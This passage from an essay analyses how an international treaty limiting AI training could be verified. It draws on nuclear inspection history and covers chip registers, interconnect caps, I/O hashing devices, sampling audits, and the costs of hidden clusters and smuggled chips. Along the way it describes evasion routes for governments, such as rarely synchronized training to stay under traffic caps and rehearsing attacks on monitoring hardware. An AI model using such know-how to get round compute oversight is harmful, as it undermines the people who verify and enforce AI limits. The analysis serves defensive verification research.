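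Iran again tried to build a secret enrichment site, this time at Fordow, near the city of Qom. It resumed tunneling into a mountain there in 2006 and later began preparing the tunnels for centrifuges. It told the IAEA about the site only in September 2009, when Western intelligence agencies had already found it and were about to announce it.

In both cases other governments learned of the plant before it could produce bomb material, so the detections were timely by the payoff model's standard. They came from informants and intelligence agencies, consistent with the National Research Council's view that human sources are the surest way to locate a hidden stockpile.

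### North Korea's declared fuel

North Korea initially fit Acton's pattern. After it accepted comprehensive safeguards, inspectors found in their first inspections that it had processed more plutonium than it had reported. They had detected undeclared activity through accounting at declared facilities, and years of diplomacy followed.

The diplomacy failed. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003, and extracted plutonium from the spent fuel of its declared reactor at Yongbyon. It tested a nuclear device in 2006. Acton's statement that no state tried to take declared material while inspectors were present is still accurate, since they had been expelled. His broader claim that proliferators "don't breakout" is harder to defend, because the one country on his list that obtained a bomb used plutonium from declared fuel after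 leaving the treaty.

### Iran without inspectors

Iran's later conduct does not fully fit the pattern either. A 2015 agreement limited its enrichment to 3.67%, but after the United States withdrew, Iran expanded its program openly. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below the roughly 90% that a bomb requires. The IAEA knew about this stock because its inspectors had been measuring it. The stock contained some 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the agency's significant quantity.

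Iran was also suspected of secret work. While the Additional Protocol applied, inspectors took samples at three suspect locations and found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain.

Most of the dates below come from an IAEA report of November 13, 2026, which Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). The events from February 2026 onward come from Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

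| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 12, 2025 | The IAEA's board finds Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement |
| June 13–24, 2025 | Israel attacks Iranian nuclear facilities; the United States strikes three on June 22; inspections stop |
| End of June 2025 | The IAEA withdraws all its inspectors for their safety |
| July 2, 2025 | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation |
| September 9, 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agree in Cairo on procedures for inspections |
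| November 20, 2025 | Iran declares the Cairo agreement void |
| January 29, 2026 | The IAEA warns that without information and access it will be unable to rule out diversion |
| February 28, 2026 | A new war begins, with further strikes on nuclear facilities |
| September 2026 | Inspectors visit the Bushehr power plant; the IAEA's board refers Iran to the UN Security Council |

In November 2026 the IAEA still had no access in Iran beyond Bushehr and could not say where the enriched uranium was. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that the often-quoted figure of 440.9 kilograms is the stock as of June 13, 2025, and that a failure to verify does not prove diversion.

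Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan is hard to classify as either declared or hidden. Iran told the IAEA about it on June 12, 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. Inspectors have never seen the plant, and its exact location remains unconfirmed, according to Weiss (2026), *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*.

The lesson for an AI treaty is that a register of declared chips goes out of date once inspectors leave. If inspectors were absent from a government's declared sites for a year, the government could add to its hidden compute by moving chips out of those sites, without secretly buying any. The other parties would then have to look for chips they had once counted.

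### Did monitoring push violators into hiding?

Showing that inspections caused the move to secret sites requires knowing what the same governments would have done without inspections. India allows a rough comparison because it never joined the NPT. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* reports that in 1963 British intelligence noted India's "evident aversion" to foreign suppliers who would insist on safeguards, and suspected that India was keeping the possibility of weapons open. In 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive. It had few inspectors to avoid and could develop the option within its ordinary nuclear program, as the displacement argument would predict.

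The Israeli and South African programs are evidence that governments have reasons for nuclear secrecy other than inspections. Both countries built weapons outside the NPT, and both were slow to acknowledge them. An NPT member that built a bomb openly would be admitting to a violation. Known facilities can also be attacked. Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed declared Iranian sites. An AI treaty that keeps the option of disabling declared data centers by force, as the MIRI draft does, would give governments a similar reason to hide some of their chips.

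Some violators may also have lacked a declared plant they could misuse, so they would have had to build or buy one even without inspections. Libya, for example, ordered much of its program from the Khan network. An AI violator would more often be able to choose between a declared site and a hidden one, since the chips at a declared site can do the forbidden work without modification. Monitoring could therefore push violations into hidden sites more often under an AI treaty than it did in the nuclear case.

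Acton's list also leaves out governments that considered building a weapon but gave up because both paths looked too risky. Those governments are the inspection system's successes. Because the list covers only violators, it shows where the known cheats went but not how many governments the inspections deterred.

The other group is the states whose cheating the IAEA did not catch. Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while in the NPT. Five are also on Acton's list, but South Korea and Yugoslavia are not, and in both cases inspectors missed the activity at the time. Other cases may remain unknown, and these are more likely to involve secret work because detection is better at declared facilities. That would strengthen Acton's claim about where violators go. Baker doubts that there are many unknown cases, because states that succeed usually want others to know and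 new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid.

Governments that sought nuclear weapons in violation of the NPT usually chose to hide the work. The outcomes support the displacement argument less than that choice does. As far as is publicly known, no state has acquired nuclear weapons while the NPT bound it not to. The secret programs that the standard inspections missed were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon. These governments either overrated their chances or valued the bomb enough to accept poor odds.

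### How well intelligence agencies did

Inspectors rely on national intelligence agencies for tips, so the risk of hiding a nuclear program depends largely on how good those agencies' intelligence is. Alex Bollfrass, then a researcher at Harvard, compared how accurately American, British, West German and East German agencies tracked nuclear programs during the Cold War. He used government archives and documents he had asked governments to declassify. In an article for Good Authority, he reports that American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while the continental European agencies' estimates were wrong half the time.

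Bollfrass reports that when the intelligence agencies misjudged a country's nuclear progress, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. The exaggerated American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 were a major exception. The ratio covers only errors, and Bollfrass does not give the number of estimates behind it. If it held for the American and British errors alone, underestimates would make up less than a tenth of the two countries' assessments.

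Other studies disagree about whether intelligence assessments tend to overestimate the risk of proliferation. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* notes that earlier studies found American forecasts tended to overestimate it. Its own comparison of American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina found no such tendency, except where analysts expected an arms race. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examines close to 200 American assessments of foreign governments' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966. Almost 80% of the testable ones were correct, and accuracy rose sharply after the late 1950s as analysts learned from early failures. Analysts might make similar mistakes in the first years of an AI treaty.

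None of these scores is a detection probability, because an agency can correctly judge that a government wants a weapon without knowing where the work is happening or when it will finish. In 1969, British intelligence promised policymakers six months' warning of an Indian atmospheric test and longer for a full-scale underground test, but cautioned that India could prepare a simple demonstration at short notice. India's 1974 explosion came without the six months' warning.

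Bollfrass also found that agencies did worse with larger and more complex nuclear programs, and that collecting more information did not seem to make up for it. If the same is true of AI, secret work will be hardest to spot in the countries with the biggest AI industries, which are also the ones a treaty most needs to cover.

He also found that intelligence assessments tended to be better where IAEA inspections were stricter. He argues that inspectors make secret weapons work much harder to conceal, even when they only check the accounts of declared facilities. This contradicts the assumption that monitoring declared facilities has no effect on secret work. The evidence is a correlation, though, and governments that accept strict inspections may be easier for intelligence agencies to assess for other reasons.

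Governments don't always act on good intelligence. *Improving Role of Intel*, a study published by the CIA, finds that a lack of timely intelligence was rarely the reason governments failed to act against proliferation. At least as often as not, policymakers had persuasive warnings but put other political, military or economic goals first. The expected penalty in the payoff model may therefore be weaker in practice than the detection probability alone would suggest.

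### What carries over to chips

Nuclear material leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. Samples can reveal traces that escape from enrichment plants. The National Research Council describes a method of estimating a reactor's lifetime plutonium production from isotopes in its graphite, reportedly to within about 2%. Computing leaves no such residue in a building. Once a violator has removed the chips and destroyed the logs, inspectors would have little physical evidence of a training run, so they need to catch it while it is happening more than nuclear inspectors do.

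Chips, however, are easier to count than nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium are measured in bulk, and every measurement has a margin of error. The United States made 76.4 tons of plutonium in its reactors at Hanford, so even an estimate accurate to 2% leaves about 1.5 tons uncertain, or more than 180 significant quantities. Chips are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, so an inspector with full access to a declared site can tell whether it holds 10,000 chips or 9,990.

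A hidden cluster also needs power for as long as it runs, while a stored warhead needs almost none. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW, and suggests monitoring power grids and off-grid generators to find large sites. It adds that some naval reactors produce power in the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might be able to generate substantial power covertly. Chips in storage draw no power, so they would be as hard to detect as hidden plutonium until someone switched them on.

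People doing secret AI research may be harder to notice than those who worked on past weapons programs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that the research itself also looks harder to detect, because chips and data centers are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint and it needs relatively few chips. The paper suggests, among other measures, anonymous channels for whistleblowers and sting operations against researchers willing to join a secret project.

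Hidden chips also lose their usefulness faster than hidden plutonium, which will still work in a bomb decades later. Chips wear out and fall behind newer ones that do more work for the same power, so a violator who hid a stock before the treaty would have a reason to use it soon. A treaty could weaken this effect by slowing the production of better chips, and better training methods could reverse it. If training methods improved threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, 1,000 hidden H100s could after two years do training that would have required 9,000 at the start.

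The most important difference may be how much inspectors can learn at a declared site without learning too much. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, arms control scholars whose work Daley applies to AI, compare weapons technologies by distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one, and integration, which is how deeply the technology is embedded in legitimate industry and other activities. Missiles in fixed silos are fairly easy to distinguish and observe from outside. Biotechnology is difficult on both counts because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may be full of unrelated trade secrets.

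Daley places large training clusters between these cases. They are industrial installations with visible needs for power, cooling and networking, but one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might need to know how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. From this, they could also learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power and which facilities support its national security work.

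Uranium is easier to monitor than computing because inspectors can measure its enrichment and distinguish reactor fuel at 3.67% from weapons-grade material at 90%. A chip looks the same whether it is running a permitted job or a forbidden one. Acton's argument depends on the IAEA being very good at monitoring what states declare. An AI treaty may never reach that standard if governments refuse to let inspectors see enough inside their data centers, and violators would then have less reason to use hidden clusters.

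## How far monitoring can close off declared data centers

The second premise of the displacement argument is that monitoring makes misusing declared compute less attractive to a violator than using a hidden cluster. In the invented example, the violator switched to hiding once inspectors had a 24% chance of catching misuse in time, and a 33% chance deterred misuse altogether. An imperfect monitoring system could therefore be enough. But it would have to work against a government trying to defeat it, and much of the equipment is still in the laboratory or on paper.

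| Tool | What it shows | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts, cameras and guarded exits | Whether registered chips are still on site | Equipment already in use for other purposes |
| Limits on traffic between servers | Whether many servers are training one model together | Small prototypes |
| Recorded network traffic | What data entered and left the site | Recorders on the market; treaty version only a design |
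| Re-running a sample of declared work | Whether the site's records are true | Software tests on small models; secure facility only a design |
| Power-off under seal | Whether idle chips stay idle | Could use ordinary meters, seals and cameras |

### Counting chips

Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips at every stage from the factory to destruction. At a declared site, inspectors could read a chip's identifying number and compare it with the register. If 2,000 of a site's 10,000 chips are missing, 14 random checks have a 96% chance of detecting at least one missing chip. If only 17 are missing, the smallest hidden cluster under the MIRI draft, inspectors would need about 1,600 checks for a 95% chance of detecting at least one.

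Between counts of the hardware, cameras and guarded exits (portals) can show whether anyone is carrying it out. Data centers already have security cameras, and the IAEA uses cameras designed to reveal tampering. Nuclear inspectors also check a plant against its design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same at data centers.

A count can't show what the chips are doing, and it depends on identifiers that are hard to forge.

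### Limiting traffic between servers

When many servers train one model, each works on different data, and after every step they must exchange gradients, the corrections to the model's weights. Servers that answer users' questions don't have to do this, because each copy of the model works alone. If inspectors capped the traffic between servers, a data center could still serve users but would train large models very slowly.

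Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate how much more data a server group sends and receives when training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, than when using it to answer users. At two bytes per weight, one set of the gradients used in training comes to about 1.3 terabytes. A group that sends and receives a set every ten seconds handles about 260 gigabytes per second. A group of 72 chips answering users produces at most about 10,000 tokens, or word fragments, per chip per second. At two bytes per token, that is 1.4 megabytes per second, less than a hundred-thousandth of the training traffic.

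They then tested the idea on two servers from Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, joined by a 100-gigabit link. A small program on each server reported the traffic every 15 seconds. The results were:

| Work on the two servers | Traffic between them |
|---|---|
| Generating text | About 10 kilobytes per second on average |
| Generating images, one request every two seconds | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second |
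| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB per second on average |
| Training with rare synchronization | Mostly none, with bursts of 150 to 200 MB per second |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a cap of 1 MB per second. Image generation came within a third of it, so a busier image service might need a higher limit. Loading a model onto the chips also briefly exceeds the cap, and inspectors would have to allow for that.

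The last row of the table shows a simple attempt at evasion using DiLoCo, a published training method in which the servers synchronize rarely, here once every 500 steps. This cut the total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 GB, but the alarm still went off. A hard cap on the transfer rate would also slow the traffic. At 1 MB per second, 100 GB would take 28 hours to transfer and 10 terabytes would take almost four months, whereas the ordinary run moved its 10 terabytes in roughly an hour and a half.

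The monitor was tested on four chips and small models, a much smaller scale than a commercial data center. It also ran as software on the inspected party's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call that version "trivially spoofable". A treaty would need separate hardware that the operator can't alter. The engineering firm Amodo has built a prototype that uses dedicated network processors to limit bandwidth outside the AI chips.

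Some kinds of training might stay under a cap even if the hardware enforcing it worked perfectly. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practicing tasks, consists mostly of generating answers rather than exchanging gradients. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether a cap would stop it, so the MIRI draft's separate limit on further training of existing models would need another tool. A cap also doesn't stop training that fits inside one group of closely linked chips. This hardly matters under a treaty that bans only the largest runs, but 100 H100s at full speed would reach the MIRI draft's limit on training new models in four months.

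### Recording traffic and re-running the work

A network tap copies the data itself, whereas a traffic cap measures only the amount. Telephone companies already use taps to carry out lawful wiretaps, and stock exchanges use them to keep records for regulators. Deutsche Börse has 60 devices capturing traffic at its Frankfurt exchange. The difficulty with using taps for an AI treaty is that they would also copy the operator's models and its customers' conversations.

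*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Oxford, describes a device at the boundary of a data center that would hash everything that enters and leaves. A hash is a short string computed from a piece of data. Any change to the data produces a different hash, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the data. The operator would keep the original data and the inspectors would keep only the hashes, so the operator could not rewrite its records later without producing a mismatch.

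Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. Optical splitters, which are little more than fused glass fibers, give the operator a copy of everything the inspectors' device sends. The operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that the device sent nothing else. The device would also randomize unused parts of the traffic and smooth out its timing, since either could carry a hidden message.

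Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed to monitor a site with 100,000 H100-generation chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second. They make the deliberately wasteful assumption that every token leaves in its own packet of about 200 bytes, so the site sends out 40 GB per second. Over a year, the inspectors would collect 200 petabytes of hashes and the operator would store 1,260 petabytes of data. At €500 per 28-terabyte drive, the operator's storage would cost about €22.5 million, which is under 1% of the price of the chips. More efficient packaging would reduce that cost by orders of magnitude.

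Nobody has built the device. A Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues point to commercial equipment that already runs at that speed, and expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months.

The design is meant to stop the results of a secret training run from leaving the building unnoticed, though it would not directly prevent the run itself. This requires all communication to pass through the device, so guards, sensors and inspections would have to rule out other routes. Cankaya and colleagues consider the largest remaining gap to be AI output that inspectors can't reproduce exactly, since small unexplained differences could carry information.

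Hashes are useful only if someone checks the data behind them. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya for MIRI, describes a way to do this. Inspectors pick hashes at random, and the operator brings the matching data into an isolated room at the site. Computers supplied by the operator, the inspectors and a third party each repeat the recorded work. A verdict leaves the room only if all the computers agree.

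Repeating a computation exactly is hard because AI chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Cankaya argues that an operator can solve this by logging the chip type, the software, the model's weights, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they processed together. He has demonstrated this with a model of about four billion weights. Cryptography might eventually make the isolated room unnecessary by letting an operator prove that it did a computation without revealing the data. One published system needed 803 seconds on an A100 to prove that a 13-billion-weight model had processed 2,048 tokens.

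Re-running the declared work confirms that it happened, but an operator may have done other work as well. To detect this, Baker and colleagues propose comparing each chip's measured power use with what the declared work should need. If the chips draw too much power, or the declared work seems unusually slow, part of their time is unaccounted for. A small job could still fall within the estimate's margin of error. Narrowing that margin might take a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. Baker and colleagues also warn that an operator might fabricate records of work that still pass a re-run, so inspectors would need further tests.

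### Switching chips off

When a treaty bans work entirely, inspectors don't need to analyze workloads if the chips have no power. They could disconnect the racks, seal them and leave a meter and a camera in place. Any meter reading from a disconnected rack would be suspicious, so inspectors wouldn't have to distinguish permitted jobs from forbidden ones, as they do with a working rack. A broken seal or a missing rack would be just as easy to interpret.

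Cankaya expects that no seal will give full assurance against a highly capable government in the near future, so cameras, sensors or guards would have to monitor the equipment too. Operators would also resist switching off chips that could be earning money. For chips that must stay on, inspectors might fill the memory with random data and then request pieces of it at unpredictable moments. A chip that returns the right data quickly enough has no memory left for a hidden job. Amodo has run initial experiments with this method.

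### Why one discovery is enough

Most computer security has to withstand attackers who can keep trying until they succeed once. A government that wants to appear compliant can't take that approach, because a single detected violation would expose it, even if inspectors had missed many others.

Cankaya takes this idea from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, who studied "covert adversaries", parties willing to cheat only if they are unlikely to be caught. Such a party stops cheating when the expected penalty exceeds the expected gain, much as in the payoff model. The defender can therefore rely on random checks instead of blocking every attempt.

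If a fraction *f* of a site's records is false, and inspectors check *n* records chosen at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

Cankaya concludes that inspectors can get useful results from a few hundred to a few thousand checks per audit. The formula doesn't include the size of the site, but a treaty limits an absolute amount of computing, which is a smaller fraction of a larger site's total. At a site with 10,000 H100s, secretly using the equivalent of 100 chips would falsify about 1% of the records, and 300 checks would probably expose it. At a site with a million H100s, the same violation would falsify 0.01%, and inspectors would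 need about 30,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding it. The formula also assumes that a check always recognizes a false record. If checks miss half of the false records they examine, inspectors need about twice as many checks.

Repeated audits also help. If each monthly audit has a 3.3% chance of exposing a violation, a year of audits has a 33% chance, which is enough to deter misuse in the invented example if the discovery comes in time. Repetition helps less against short violations. At realistic speeds, 1,000 H100s finish a forbidden run in less than a month, so the run might face only one audit.

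Cankaya notes that a government could rehearse an attack on its own copy of the monitoring equipment and wait to use the attack until it works reliably. Cankaya also notes that the government could blame a mismatch on a technical fault, sometimes truthfully. Because the sampling treats a single mismatch as evidence of cheating, one accidental failure is enough to accuse an honest operator. If one honest record in 10,000 fails its check by accident, an audit of 3,000 records has a 26% chance of raising at least one false alarm at a site that has done nothing wrong.

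A second sample would help inspectors tell honest faults from false records. If they respond to a mismatch by checking 300 more records, an honest site has a 3% chance of another failure, while a site with 1% false records has a 95% chance. This works for random faults but not for a software bug that produces the same error everywhere. Cankaya therefore wants extensive testing before deployment to learn what ordinary faults look like, and an agreed procedure for investigating mismatches in increasing detail until they are found to be either errors or intentional.

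Together, the tools could close off declared data centers to prohibited large training runs, which occupy thousands of chips for weeks and would leave traces in several records at once. This is less certain for reinforcement learning and small runs, where misusing declared compute may remain the easiest way to violate a treaty. In 2025, Baker and colleagues judged that violators could probably get around the technical tools until research had made substantial progress, but that interviews and whistleblower programs could begin with little preparation.

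### Effects on hidden clusters

According to Baker and colleagues, a monitoring system is about as likely to detect a violation as its weakest part, because a rational violator will choose the path that part covers. This rule closely resembles the displacement argument, but they apply it only when the paths don't differ much in their other drawbacks and the violator doesn't combine small violations on several of them. The displacement argument also assumes, as the invented example did at first, that monitoring declared sites doesn't affect the hidden path. Several features of that monitoring make this unlikely.

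The chip register is the clearest case, because a government that wants to equip a hidden cluster from its declared sites has to remove chips that inspectors count and get them past cameras that inspectors installed. If the count in the invented example has an even chance of revealing the loss in time, independently of other ways of finding the cluster, the overall detection probability rises from 0.15 to about 0.58, and the value of hiding falls from 25 to roughly −100.

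Chips could eventually enforce the register themselves. Baker and colleagues describe processors that slow down unless they receive a periodic license. Inspectors would issue licenses only to compliant sites, so a diverted chip would soon be useless. But researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of commercial chips. Existing AI chips may also have flaws that nobody can repair, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

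Monitoring could also make it harder to staff a hidden project. Baker and colleagues counted 287 credited contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They suggest that inspectors meet employees of declared sites regularly so that whistleblowers can speak safely. Inspectors who knew these employees would probably notice if several dozen specialists stopped coming to work. This protection would weaken if AI systems took over more of the research, or if the government used a small group that had never worked at a declared site.

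A good register also leaves fewer buildings to search. In a hypothetical country, 500 buildings look like large data centers from outside, and one of them houses a hidden cluster. An intelligence agency that can investigate 20 buildings a year has a 4% chance of finding it in the first year without a register. If inspectors have already accounted for 450 of the other buildings, the chance rises to 40%. This advantage disappears if the hidden cluster doesn't look like a data center, but otherwise monitoring declared sites can improve the search even if inspectors never go anywhere else. This could partly explain Bollfrass's finding that intelligence on nuclear programs was better where inspections were stricter.

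A large declared industry can also help a hidden project. It keeps experienced engineers and suppliers in business, and the project could draw on both. Its legitimate purchases also provide an innocent explanation for equipment that would otherwise attract attention. A treaty that shut the industry down would remove this cover, but it would also end services that people want to keep.

How closely the two paths are linked therefore depends mostly on where the hidden chips come from. Monitoring declared sites makes diversion from those sites much riskier. It has less effect on new chips that disappear before delivery, which inspectors would have to follow from the factory. Chips that a government never registered are the hardest case, because no count will show them missing.

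## What a hidden cluster costs and what it can do

The third premise of the displacement argument, that a hidden cluster is still worth building, depends partly on the cost of the attempt (c) and the benefit of completing it (B). The invented example set these at 30 and 100. Based on rough estimates for real clusters, the money alone would probably deter few large governments. Getting the chips would be harder than paying for the cluster. The benefit would depend on how much more capable the owner's AI could become than the AI everyone else may legally use.

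### The price of an ordinary cluster

Scher and colleagues' figure of $500,000 for 16 H100s works out to about $31,000 per chip. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, lists makers' prices for several large orders. Most of the H100 orders come to $25,000 per chip. Newer chips provide more computing for the money. In the two largest orders, at least half the chips were Nvidia's newer B200s, and the price was between $15,000 and $18,000 per H100-equivalent. For 2026, $20,000 per H100-equivalent is a reasonable middle figure.

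Power needs are fairly well known. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of about a kilowatt per H100-equivalent is close to what the largest sites use. Epoch AI estimates that the chips and servers at Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, draw 946 megawatts for 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 0.85 kilowatts each. Cooling and other overheads add about 30% on average at the 96 sites Epoch covers.

The other inputs below are round assumptions, not published prices: $10 million per megawatt for the building, cooling and electrical equipment, 8 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity, and teams of 50, 150 and 500 people who each cost $300,000 a year. The table covers construction and two years of operation.

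| Item | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $20 million | $200 million | $2 billion |
| Building and cooling | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Electricity | $2 million | $18 million | $180 million |
| Staff | $30 million | $90 million | $300 million |
| Total | $62 million | $408 million | $3.5 billion |

Chips make up more than half the cost of the largest site, but at the smallest site, staff cost more than chips. The staff figures are the least certain, because a government could pay its researchers much less or assign people who already work for it.

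### What hiding adds

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips resell for up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and one broker's order of 2,400 H100s came to $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. The next table assumes a 75% premium on chips, and that secrecy raises the cost of the building by half and delays the project by a year. During that year, the staff must still be paid, and the chips lose a fifth of their value as better ones are released.

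| Added by hiding | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium on chips | $15 million | $150 million | $1.5 billion |
| Building | $5 million | $50 million | $500 million |
| One year's delay | $19 million | $85 million | $550 million |
| Total added | $39 million | $285 million | $2.6 billion |
| Full cost of the hidden cluster | $101 million | $693 million | $6 billion |

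On these assumptions, hiding a cluster raises its cost by 60% to 75%. The table leaves out lost efficiency. If hidden chips ran at 30% of their rated speed instead of 40%, the project would need a third more of them to finish on time. But a government that sets aside chips it bought lawfully before the treaty pays no premium, which reduces the added cost of 10,000 H100-equivalents from $285 million to $135 million.

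With the invented example's 15% chance of detection and a penalty twice the benefit, a violator expects to gain whenever the benefit B is more than about 1.8 times the cost c. The cost of the 10,000-chip site would therefore deter only a government that valued the result at less than about $1.3 billion. For the 100,000-chip site, the threshold is about $11 billion. A government that expected the forbidden AI to shift the military balance would probably value it at far more than either amount.

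### Chips without a known owner

A treaty that tracked chips could make them unavailable at any price. Its success would depend first on how many existing chips the parties could account for. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses company disclosures and analysts' figures to estimate who owns the world's AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier chips to specific companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it assigns 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones.

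Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, because a cluster that size would need every missing chip in the world.

The bound assumes that chips with a known owner are safe, but inspectors can know who owns chips without knowing where they are. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 3 million of the 20.2 million chips (15%), although it looked only for large sites and a treaty body could search more thoroughly. A government could also take chips from a company it controls and help the company explain why they are missing.

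This matters most for the United States, because five American companies control about two-thirds of the world's computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), so the five own at least 10 million. If Chinese inspectors could not account for 1% of those chips, the missing ones would be enough for a 100,000-chip cluster.

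### Smuggled chips

Chip smuggling into China gives some evidence of how many chips can leave legal channels. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but dealers have smuggled them in. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China this way by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, which is about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's.

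Epoch AI reached this range by two methods. It first took known allegations of diversion, totaling almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false claims and undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China by their likely sales, which gave 700,000. Two earlier estimates, by the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk, have ranges that overlap with Epoch AI's. The overlap is weaker support than it would be if the estimates were independent, because ChinaTalk built on the center's figures and Epoch AI borrowed part of the center's method.

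Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged diversions, and most of the claims have not yet been tested in court. In the larger case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company, although they explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China in the indictment. The other case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors and that Nvidia could list about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, puts Megaspeed's imports from 2022 to 2025 at $4.6 billion. It thinks its findings almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips because it examined only six months of government records.

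Smuggled chips may already be used for frontier AI work. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* relays a report by The Information, based on six unnamed sources, that the Chinese company DeepSeek was training its next major model on such chips. Nvidia disputed this, according to the title of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*.

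If the allegations against Supermicro's employees are true, one group diverted about 141,000 H100-equivalents, more than enough for the largest cluster in the cost tables. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of smuggling, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. It based the one-quarter figure partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The figure includes smuggling discovered only when a repeat offender's arrest exposes earlier deals, by which time the chips may have been running for months. It is therefore different from the detection probability in the payoff model.

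### Chips hidden before a treaty and chips diverted after it

The smuggling figures are a better guide to what a government could hide before a treaty than to what it could divert afterward. Smugglers have worked in a market where nobody keeps a complete register of chips. Under a treaty, inspectors would track each new chip from the factory, and Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any plant that inspectors could not track. They expect this would be technically sufficient today. Smugglers who now have to deceive a manufacturer and a customs office would also have to deceive inspectors from a rival government.

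In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) warns that states may stockpile chips if they expect a ban. They may also refuse to open military data centers to inspectors. Smuggled chips are especially hard to find because they often lack the sales records that investigators would use to trace them. But many of the smuggled chips in China are probably not hidden from its government, since selling them is legal there. A Chinese government that joined a treaty in good faith could register them.

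Chips hidden before a treaty also wear out. A commenter on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* suggests that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If a 10,000-chip cluster loses a fifth of its chips each year, its owner must find 2,000 replacements annually or let the cluster shrink. Inspectors would probably notice if that many went missing from a declared site with 10,000 chips. The owner could instead hide spare chips at the start, but this would cost more upfront.

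### How much training a hidden cluster could do

At 40% of its rated speed, an H100 performs about 400 trillion useful operations per second, so a cluster of 10,000 performs about 4 × 10^18 per second. The cluster would pass 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit on a training run, in about three days. The table gives the time for other clusters and FLOP totals, including the limits in the looser drafts.

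| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 293 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 293 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 293 days |
| 1.1 million (Colossus 2) | 38 minutes | 6 hours | 3 days | 26 days |

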